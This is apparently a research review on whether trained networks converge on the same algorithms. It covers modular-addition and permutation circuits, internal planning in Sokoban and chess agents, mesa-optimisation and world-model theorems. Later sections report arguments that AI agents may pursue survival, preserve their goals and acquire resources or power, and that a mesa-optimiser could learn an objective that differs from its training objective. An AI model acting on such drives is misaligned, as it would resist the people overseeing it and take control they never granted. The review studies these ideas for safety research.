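Pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) )

Here a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring hours. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the inputs are directly opposite each other on the clock. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the method can't distinguish them.

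Researchers can use this weakness to tell the methods apart. In one of the two networks, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network compensated for the weakness by using several circles, each with the hours in a different order, so that inputs opposite each other on one circle were closer together on another. Its best single circle gave 33% accuracy, while three circles together gave 91%.

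### What makes a network switch

The two networks differed in their attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes to the network's next computation. In the Clock network, these contributions depended on the inputs, which let the network multiply one input's numbers by another's. In the Pizza network, Zhong and colleagues had fixed the contributions to be equal. This left mainly layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The Pizza method needs only an absolute value, which two such units can compute.

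To find where the switch happens, they blended the two designs:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

The attention rate, α, sets the mix of learned attention and fixed attention, in which every value is one. It runs from 0 (fully fixed) to 1 (fully learned). Networks with a low rate mostly used Pizza and those with a high rate mostly used Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved to a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width adds more capability to the ReLU layers than to attention. Some networks near the boundary may have used Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

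These results cover only the networks that used circles. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, 34% used circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the hours along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those networks use for later study. So networks can reach perfect accuracy on even this simple task with at least two known algorithms, and probably more.

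### One description that covers both

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can both carry out breadth-first search. Their algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks addition modulo a large number into additions modulo smaller ones.

Twelve is 3 × 4, so you can work out 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock by using a 3-hour clock and a 4-hour clock. On the 3-hour clock, the inputs become 1 and 0 and the sum is 1, which leaves 1, 4, 7 and 10 as possible answers. On the 4-hour clock, they become 2 and 3 and the sum is again 1, which leaves 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

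This exact method doesn't work for a 59-hour clock, because 59 is prime and there are no smaller clocks to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are near one another after the numbers on the clock are reordered. A neuron can pick out such a set if its activity follows a wave around the clock.

On a 7-hour clock, for example, the correct answer for inputs 3 and 4 is 0. Suppose the network uses three waves that all peak at 0. The wave with one cycle per lap is positive at 6, 0 and 1, the wave with two cycles at 3, 0 and 4, and the wave with three cycles at 2, 0 and 5. None of these sets is an exact coset, but 0 is the only number in all three. If the network adds the waves, 0 scores 3 and every other number scores −0.5. With only the first wave, 0 would score 1 and its neighbours 0.62, a much narrower lead.

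How many waves does a large clock need? McCracken and colleagues model a network that uses m wave frequencies chosen at random. They prove that, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > [ 2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ) ] / [ ln(π/δ) − 1 ]

where n is the number of hours. For a 90% chance of a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score (ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.1), a 59-hour clock needs 5 frequencies. A clock with 59,000 hours needs only 11. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

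They also fitted waves to the neurons of simple feedforward networks and of the two attention designs, with one to four layers. In most settings, replacing the neurons' real inputs with these fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy. On a 66-hour clock, which does have smaller clocks inside it, the networks more often used frequencies that produce exact cosets. These results are good evidence that the same kind of structure recurs across designs. However, feedforward networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency instead of a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

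Whether Clock and Pizza networks share an algorithm depends on how abstractly it is described. Both combine several waves that agree only on the correct answer, but Clock networks do this by multiplying coordinates and Pizza networks by taking a midpoint. Each level of description supports a prediction that the other doesn't. The abstract one can be used to predict how many frequencies a network will need on a larger clock. Predicting which sums a Pizza network will be least confident about requires the detailed one, which makes it more useful for finding a network's weak spots.

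### Rearranging parcels

Addition on a clock combines the members of a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and the set includes an operation to undo each one. The 120 ways of rearranging five parcels on five shelves also form a group, known as S₅. Here the order matters, because swapping the parcels on shelves 1 and 2, then those on shelves 2 and 3, gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

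Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to predict the single rearrangement of five objects that has the same effect as two given ones. They proposed that the networks do this by multiplying matrices. Each rearrangement corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplying two of these gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Under this proposal, a network tests each possible answer by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes that answer. The numbers on the diagonal then add up to the number of objects back in their original places, which is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for a wrong one.

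A set of matrices that stands in for a group like this is called a representation, a different sense of the word from the one in the rest of this report. The 5 × 5 grids can be broken down into smaller representations. Those that can't be broken down any further are called irreducible, and S₅ has six of them, apart from a trivial one. The simplest of the six is the sign, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. A network could use any combination of them that distinguishes all 120 rearrangements, so there are many solutions of the same general kind.

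Chughtai and colleagues used this to separate two versions of Olah and colleagues' universality conjecture (a circuit here is a set of connected parts that does a particular job):

- **Weak universality:** networks follow the same underlying principles, but the features and circuits that carry them out are partly arbitrary.
- **Strong universality:** networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits.

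They found evidence for the weak version and against the strong one. Across seven groups and two architectures, the networks' internal activity fitted the matrix method. But when they trained 50 networks on S₅ with different seeds, the networks learned different representations and different numbers of them. Most often a network learned two, typically the sign and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation. The networks learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size, and some learned five-dimensional ones, so size alone doesn't explain which representations a network learns.

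### A dispute over what the networks had learned

The evidence for weak universality depends on having identified the algorithm correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the S₅ experiment with the same setup but found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the simple case of the sign. They argue that the networks use cosets instead.

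One of their neurons, for instance, helps to detect whether two rearrangements, made one after the other, take a parcel from shelf 1 to shelf 5. The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on whether it puts the parcel on shelf 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the parcel it puts on shelf 5 comes from shelf 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the first puts the parcel on shelf 2 and the second moves shelf 2's parcel to shelf 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second moves shelf 4's parcel to shelf 5 instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. So a total of zero means that the parcel from shelf 1 ends up on shelf 5. Any rearrangement can be identified from 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting and ending shelves.

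A ReLU unit loses part of this information because it also turns negative totals into zero. Stander and colleagues reasoned that absolute values should work better, since they are zero only when the total is zero. When they replaced the ReLU units in their trained networks with absolute values, the loss fell and accuracy stayed at 100%. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. Chughtai and colleagues had used the match between the networks' scores and the matrix formula as important evidence, but Stander and colleagues argue that the match would also appear if a network counted the cosets that two rearrangements share.

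Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts describe single neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. In the networks they examined, each neuron drew on a single irreducible representation and also responded to cosets. The representation shuffles a small set of learned vectors, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of them. This explains the preference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, because the standard representation can work with 5 vectors and so 25 neurons, while the other representation of the same size needs at least 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

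Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations more strictly. They turned each one into a program that had to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network in less time than trying every input would take. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained from different random starts. The program based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them, possibly in part because it made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

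Even the newer explanation, the best current account, gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks. Many of these had circuits with missing pairs of vectors, or with parts that didn't fit together as the theory requires. Some also had a higher loss and larger parameters, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. Weak universality still holds, since every network had both kinds of structure in its neurons, but researchers changed their minds twice in two years about which algorithm was supposed to be universal. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear for every group, but they tested only clock addition and rely on the work of Stander and colleagues for rearrangements.

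### Comparing circuits in larger networks

Nobody can yet work out every step of a large network's computation, so researchers often compare circuits instead. He et al. compared circuits in 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. Each network had six hidden units and learned to report whether it had read an odd or even number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

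To find the units that mattered, He and colleagues ran a network on two different strings and copied the activity of some units from one run into the other. If those units carry the running answer, the output should change to the answer for the string the activity came from. The circuit's size is the smallest number of units for which this works more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

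He and colleagues also tested six language models with the design of GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Ana and Ben reached the depot, Ben handed a parcel to", where the answer is "Ana". Five of the models differed only in their seeds. At the 90% threshold, all five needed two of their 144 attention heads. At 95%, some needed two and others three. For one language model, the number at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training.

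These counts are weak evidence of different algorithms. One network might store the running answer in two units and another in three, but both could update it in the same way. A circuit can also grow from two heads to three because its success rate with two fell from just above the threshold to just below it. He and colleagues did show that equally accurate networks distribute computation differently, which matters to anyone hoping to find the same parts in every model.

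Even two circuits extracted from one network for the same task can look different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from five language models, all for the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated extractions with words of the same kind. A circuit found with rare words generally worked for common ones too, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99% of their performance. The same tests can detect a real difference, as they did in a separate task designed to need two different rules.

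A comparison between two networks needs to show that their circuits differ more than circuits repeatedly extracted from the same network do. It should also test what the circuits do, not just list their parts.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, made such a functional comparison across three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu grouped attention heads by which words they attend to, disabled one group at a time, and compared the damage with that from disabling random heads in the same layers. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, a different group mattered most in each model:

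| Model | Accuracy before | Most important heads attend to | Change when disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90% | The previous word | −82 points |
| OLMo 1B | 88% | The repeated name | −32 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 59% | The other name | −18 points |

Across four tasks and three models, no two of the twelve combinations had the same most important group of attention heads with an effect of similar size. This standard is strict. In OLMoE, heads that attend to the previous word mattered most in three of the four tasks, but these cases did not count as matches because the sizes of the effects differed. Disabling such heads may also damage much of a model's processing, not just its method for the task.

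The models had different training data, architectures or both, so Xu's results can't show which caused the differences. Earlier studies reviewed by Bayat Makou and colleagues found consistent circuits for the same name task across Pythia models of different sizes. Together, these findings fit the idea that circuits are more alike when models share more of their design and data. Numbers from different studies can't safely be combined, though. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of prompts, while He and colleagues report at least 98.9% accuracy for all their models, including GPT-2 small, so the two studies must have used quite different prompts or scoring methods.

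### How much depends on the course of a run

If two networks have the same task, data, architecture and settings but learn different algorithms, the difference must come from the training runs themselves. Path dependence is the degree to which the result of training depends on the course of a run, including its random starting values and the order of its data. The variation among He and colleagues' 30 recurrent networks is an example, but Zhong and colleagues' switch from Pizza to Clock at higher attention rates is not, because they changed the architecture.

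One simple measure of path dependence is the chance that two randomly chosen runs end with different results. The recurrent networks fell into groups of ten, nineteen and one, so this chance is about 50%. It would be zero if the runs were compared by accuracy, and it could change if the threshold for identifying a circuit changed.

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained 20 networks on S₅ with different seeds. All of them memorised the training examples within 390 steps, but they took between 27,600 and 160,500 steps to solve new ones. Jeong and colleagues had worked out beforehand, from the group alone, that two irreducible representations offered equally compact solutions. Despite the variation in timing, all 20 networks settled on the same one, the standard representation. Jeong and colleagues don't know why, but one possible reason is that it needs fewer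 neurons, as Wu and colleagues calculated.

This seems to conflict with the variety that Chughtai and colleagues found across 50 seeds, perhaps partly because the two studies measured different things. Chughtai and colleagues counted every representation that correlated even slightly with a network's scores, whereas Jeong and colleagues asked which of the two compact ones was stronger. The networks in Jeong and colleagues' study also varied. In eight of the 20, a large part of the embeddings lay outside the predicted solution, although the networks still solved the task.

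The shared outcome was also easy to change. In a random start, about 13% of a network's embedding falls within each of the two solutions by chance. When Jeong and colleagues raised this to 15% for the solution that networks don't normally learn, the networks learned it in three of ten runs. At 18%, they learned it in all ten. Testing only random seeds would have made the result seem almost independent of where a run begins, because random seeds rarely produce a start that favours the other solution enough to change the outcome.

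Measuring path dependence properly would take more than a handful of seeds. Researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as the same algorithm, and check how often their method gives the same answer twice for one network. They would need enough runs to catch uncommon results, since twenty runs have about a 12% chance of missing an algorithm that appears in one run in ten. They would also need to train for long enough to see whether differences between networks fade. In Mutlu's experiment with handwritten digits, the differences did not fade.

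Researchers can test when the result becomes fixed by changing a run partway through. They could save a network during training, make several copies, and continue training each on the data in a different order. If the copies end up alike but networks trained separately from the beginning do not, the outcome was probably settled before the save. The copies share the early part of training, so this takes less compute than complete new runs. Jeong and colleagues did something similar by altering networks at step 5,000. When they pushed the embeddings away from the eventual solution, training reversed the change within 1,400 steps and the delay did not increase.

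## Whether training converges on internal optimisation

A network that adds hours on a clock face scores every hour and outputs the highest-scoring one. In a loose sense it picks the best of several options, but few people would call it a planner. Under the stricter definition used by Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training algorithms such as gradient descent are optimisers because they search for parameter values that give a low loss. If gradient descent produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". Its search objective is the mesa-objective, and the loss or reward the engineers chose is the base objective.

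Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system passes this test, because for any system, even a bottle cap, they can define an objective that its behaviour perfectly satisfies. They have to look at the steps inside the system. Even then they need some judgement, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimiser.

### Why training might favour search

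Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network that learns the game has no need to search. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off when a task comes in so many versions that most of them are new to the network. They illustrate this with a small model. Suppose there are N versions, each needing its own policy, and training has P bits of "optimisation power" to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of these bits. Training has to spread the rest over all N versions, as ready-made habits, but the network can apply its own x bits to whichever version it faces. Each version therefore gets a total of

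(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. For example, let P be 1,000 and let x bits of search cost x² bits to build:

| Versions (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits from habits | Total per version | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

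In what Hubinger and colleagues call a toy model, a robot that works in only two warehouses gains almost nothing from search, while one that works in sixty should rely on it almost entirely. The model assumes that a search routine is equally hard to build however varied the task is, and that training finds the best trade-off.

Their other main argument concerns compression. A list of every turn in a long maze is long, but a general method for finding paths is short. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it might produce the general method even if it uses only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also think that training a network to predict people could encourage search, because people plan, and a network that can model their planning might reuse the same machinery for its own planning.

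There are also reasons to doubt that training will produce networks that search internally. Search takes time to run, so any pressure towards fast answers favours heuristics that don't require it. If engineers build a search routine into the system by hand, training is less likely to produce another. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, and a partial search algorithm may be no better than none, so training could fail to find a network that searches even if it would be the best solution.

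If the reasons in favour outweigh those against, they support the convergence claim that training tends to produce networks that search internally across a range of hard and varied tasks. Hubinger and colleagues don't make that claim, and they say that the conditions for mesa-optimisation are very poorly understood. Showing that training sometimes produces such networks is much easier, since one well-studied example would be enough. To show a tendency, researchers would need to choose many independently trained networks before anyone knew whether they searched, and then count those that didn't.

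### Planning to push boxes

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network called DRC, which runs its activity through the same few layers several times before each move. They trained it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or any search code. The trained network still behaves somewhat like a planner; for instance, it solves more levels when it gets a few extra steps of computation before its first move.

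In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside one of these agents. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activity, to predict whether the agent would next push a box off each square and, if so, in which direction. Each prediction used only the activity for its own square, yet together the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. Several paths appeared to grow at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to change when a route turned out to be blocked.

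To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the agent's internal activity along the short route, and the pattern for the first step of the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. With random patterns of similar strength, the ranges were 28% to 34% for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

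An agent can follow a plan without having compared it with any alternative. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) therefore reserves the word "search" for generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. The DRC agent it studies clearly had plans, since a probe could predict at least 90% of its box movements 50 steps ahead. At the start of some levels the agent walked in circles, apparently to gain time, and its plan improved faster during the circling. Forcing it to wait for six steps first removed about 75% of this early circling. But the researchers found no sign that the agent represented the value of a plan, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search.

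A year later, largely the same team reached a different conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the network's mechanism from its parameters:

1. Near each box and target, the network activates units that stand for a move in a particular direction from a particular square.
2. With each pass through the layers, learned connections extend these moves into paths, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
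3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases its last few steps, so that another path can take over.
4. If two paths for the same box compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both paths were active at first, and then one shut off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active. Erasing the stored activity of all 59 groups of path units lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing a random 37 of those groups lowered it by 41.3%. Erasing the 37 non-path groups lowered it by 10.5%.

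This looks like search, since the network builds candidate paths, prunes them and picks one. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. The strength of a path works rather like a score, which targets raise and obstacles lower. The training reward also deducted 0.1 for every step, but the path activity doesn't record length. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path finishes connecting first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths. So the network represents part of what it favours as a score, but its preference for shorter paths is a side effect of timing.

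Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. That seems right on a fairly generous reading of "explicitly represented". They also found the path units and the connections that extend them in four other networks trained from different seeds, and most of the networks showed the same kind of competition between directions. This is evidence of convergence, but over a narrow range, because all five networks had the same design and learned the same game. The design also suits this method unusually well. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each square and repeatedly applies the same connections at every square, which lets a path spread across a grid.

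Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan. Researchers chose to study DRC because it already behaved like a planner, so these results can't show how often training produces planners.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search, but its policy network, which suggests moves, also plays strongly without the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied how it does this by replacing the network's activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. In some positions, replacing the activity for squares involved in good future moves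 had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. Some attention heads also carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions. Processing several lines is closer to search than following a single stored plan, but these results don't show that the network chooses a move because the line that follows scores best.

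In many positions, the trained chess network apparently does not act as an internal optimiser. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end, and 23,601 of the same kind that the network solved. Look-ahead was also working in the "forgotten" puzzles. The correct move was a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these forgotten puzzles.

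Leela also has a part that predicts who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this part rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. An optimiser that acted purely on its own search would have played the better-rated move. The network therefore contains look-ahead and something like an objective, but they don't always determine what it does.

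Leela's training games come from self-play guided by the hand-written search, and its policy network learns to reproduce how often that search visited each move. The network's look-ahead may be a compressed copy of a search that engineers wrote, so it is weaker evidence that training produces search when nothing in the training signal comes from one. Sandmann and colleagues used the same network as Jenner and colleagues, so their results shouldn't count as separate cases of convergence.

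### Language models

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers do this by doing linear regression on the examples, and so optimise the regression loss internally.

A short calculation shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose the examples are pairs of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, and the aim is to find weights w such that w · xᵢ is close to yᵢ. If w starts at zero and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, one step of gradient descent gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

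η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, with η = 0.2, the new weight is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. A simplified attention head can compute the same sum in one pass by comparing the new input with each earlier input and adding up the earlier outputs, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one.

Whether this makes the network an optimiser is debatable. It computes the result of an optimisation step, but it may contain only the final formula, without representing the loss or comparing any alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues also object that in-context regression isn't agentic behaviour, since predicting the next number more accurately doesn't involve planning to bring anything about.

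Ordinary language models are even further from this idealised case. Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer, but not the formula's. Language models' attention heads also normalise the matches in a way the formula does not, and the models learned from ordinary text instead of regression problems. A mechanism that works in small transformers trained on regression may therefore explain little about how a large model uses a prompt.

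Other researchers have looked for planning in language models more directly. Taufeeque and colleagues cite evidence that these models represent words before writing them, in tasks such as poetry and stacking blocks. For instance, a model writing a rhyming couplet could settle on the final word before it begins the second line. That would be a plan in the sense used for the Sokoban agents, but it wouldn't show that the model had compared several endings. Taufeeque and colleagues add that each such explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, holds only for the prompt it came from.

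Language models can also plan in writing. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which corrects its own mistakes as it writes out its reasoning. If a model writes down several plans, compares them and picks one, the model and its text together carry out a search, even if no single pass through the network does. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that the ability to store intermediate results makes search easier to learn. But a written search doesn't show whether the model has an objective of its own or only the one in its instructions. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

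There is good evidence that training can produce internal search, and fairly good evidence that it does so repeatedly for one network design on one game. There is no suitable sample yet for judging whether this tendency holds across tasks and designs, because nobody in these studies trained several networks on each of a varied set of hard tasks and counted how many searched.

### What a capable agent must contain

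Another approach is to prove that any system that performs well enough must have a certain internal structure, whatever its design. John Wentworth set out this kind of argument in 2021 under the name "selection theorems". The idea is that if a process selects systems for high performance, anything proved about all high performers also applies to the systems it selects.

An older theorem of this kind proves less than it seems to. The good regulator theorem (Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, 1970) is famous for the conclusion that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the "model" could be a policy that takes the same action in every situation.

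Richens and colleagues prove something more substantial. They consider an agent that receives a goal as input, such as "reach door 14, then return to the loading bay". The depth of a goal is the number of steps like these that the agent must complete in order. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, the reconstructed probability P̂ satisfies

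|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For example, suppose a robot's attempt to climb a ramp succeeds 90% of the time. If δ is 0.1 and n is 101, someone who could see only the robot's choices could work out this probability to within about 4.5 percentage points. If n were 10,001, the error would be at most about 0.45 points.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we tell the robot that it will make 100 attempts at the ramp, and that its first move must commit it to either at most k successes or more than k. When k is 50 it should choose "more than k", and when k is 99 it should choose "at most k". A good agent switches at around k = 90, and the switching point reveals the probability of success without the robot having to report it.

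The theorem assumes that the environment has fixed probabilities and a finite number of states, all reachable from one another. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The theorem guarantees little about rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the permitted error in the example with n = 101 is almost five times that probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices reveal no useful information about the probabilities.

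They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee of accuracy. But the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

Later work relaxes several of these conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces good performance on every goal with good average performance. Nayebi also reduces prediction to bets. If the better of two opposite bets wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, its relative loss is

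δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If a door is open 80% of the time and the robot bets against this in one case out of ten, then m = 0.3, w = 0.1 and the loss is 7.5%. An agent with a low average loss can't often be wrong about bets that are far from even. So if two histories lead to the same current observation but call for opposite bets, the agent's memory must distinguish them. For example, a robot facing a closed door might need to remember whether it saw someone lock the door.

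Nayebi derives a convergence theorem from this. Suppose two agents of any design face the same tests, their losses approach zero, and their memories keep only the distinctions that the tests require. Then their memories divide up the possible histories in the same way, and each can be translated into the other by relabelling. But trained networks may well keep superfluous distinctions, and the theorem applies only to what the tests cover. Representational agreement of this kind is stronger evidence for shared features than for shared search.

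The world-model theorem also depends on what the tests cover. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent can be expected to handle every goal in a large world, so a capable agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions that matter for its own goals. Two warehouse robots with different jobs might need to model different parts of the same building. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the earlier proofs recover the model by giving the agent different tasks and observing how its policy changes. It instead examines what an agent's memory must hold when the agent isn't told which task or environment it is in.

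### From a world model to an optimiser

An optimiser that plans needs at least a way to predict the results of its options, an objective for scoring those results, and a procedure for generating options and picking a high-scoring one. The theorems establish only the first of these. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

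A huge table could list a good action for every goal and every history. Someone could recover the probability of success from its responses to the bets about the ramp, just as they could from a planner's. But using the table involves no prediction or comparison, and all of the planning could have happened when someone filled it in. A weather model, by contrast, predicts but doesn't choose actions.

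No real network could store a complete table because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. A network that handled all of them would have to compute many of its choices afresh from something more compact, and a world model combined with search is an obvious candidate. This is Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument, with an added reason to think that the network already contains a world model. The argument makes internal search more likely in very general agents but doesn't prove it, because habits that apply to many similar goals could also save space. The proof by Richens and colleagues needs good performance on only a small set of simple goals, which a table could provide.

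The theorems also don't determine what goal an agent pursues. In all of these proofs, the agent is given a goal from outside and is good at achieving whichever one it receives. Older results, such as Leonard Savage's work on rational choice, do assign an objective to an agent, by showing that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules behaves as though they were maximising expected utility. But Richens and colleagues observe that one may be able to assign a utility function and a world model even to a policy that acts purely at random, so an objective that fits an agent's behaviour needn't appear in the computation that produces that behaviour.

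### The same search with different objectives

The separation between search and objective is easiest to see in a planner written by hand. Its choice can be written as

best plan = the p that maximises U(M(p))

where M predicts the result of plan p and U scores that result. If engineers replace U, they get different behaviour from the same M and the same search. A robot that finds the shortest route to door 14 can use the identical routine to find the shortest route to the charger, or to the nearest red object. Hubinger and colleagues give a real example in the programs that play chess, Go and shogi. These use the same kind of hand-written tree search, though what counts as a good position is different in each game.

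In a trained network the parts may be harder to separate, as the Sokoban agent's preference for short paths shows. But training cannot directly choose U, because it changes the network only according to its outputs. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors, the agent that heads for doors and the one that heads for red things could both plan with the same map and path-finding method. Both would earn the same reward, so the network's other biases or its random starting values would have to determine which one training produces.

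Training could therefore converge on search without converging on an objective. This would be a version of weak universality, in which networks share a method but the particulars depend partly on chance. The Sokoban replications don't show whether this happens, because they compared how the five networks build and select paths. They didn't test what each network would favour if boxes and targets no longer appeared together in the usual way. An experiment could test this by training many planners on levels where two objectives always coincide, examining their internals to confirm that each one searches, and then giving them levels where the objectives conflict.

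## Instrumental convergence among agents that have goals

Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with different final goals may choose some of the same means, as when robots with different jobs all stop to charge their batteries. The claim is about the means an agent would choose given its final goal, regardless of what produced the agent or the goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that more resources would help with almost any goal, because all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and energy. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed five convergent subgoals: surviving, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney suggests that many or all of these are forms of power or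 ways to get it, and much of the recent debate is about power.

The online reference article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of explorers who find giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. They can't tell what the structure is for, but they can guess that someone built it for a purpose, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with making almost anything. A diamond factory and a paperclip factory could use the same power line, even though their products may have no kind of atom in common.

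### Useful, worth pursuing and pursued

Bostrom's thesis goes from the usefulness of certain means to the claim that many intelligent agents would have reason to pursue them, and then to the prediction that they probably will. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, and David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, both object that usefulness alone doesn't establish either conclusion.

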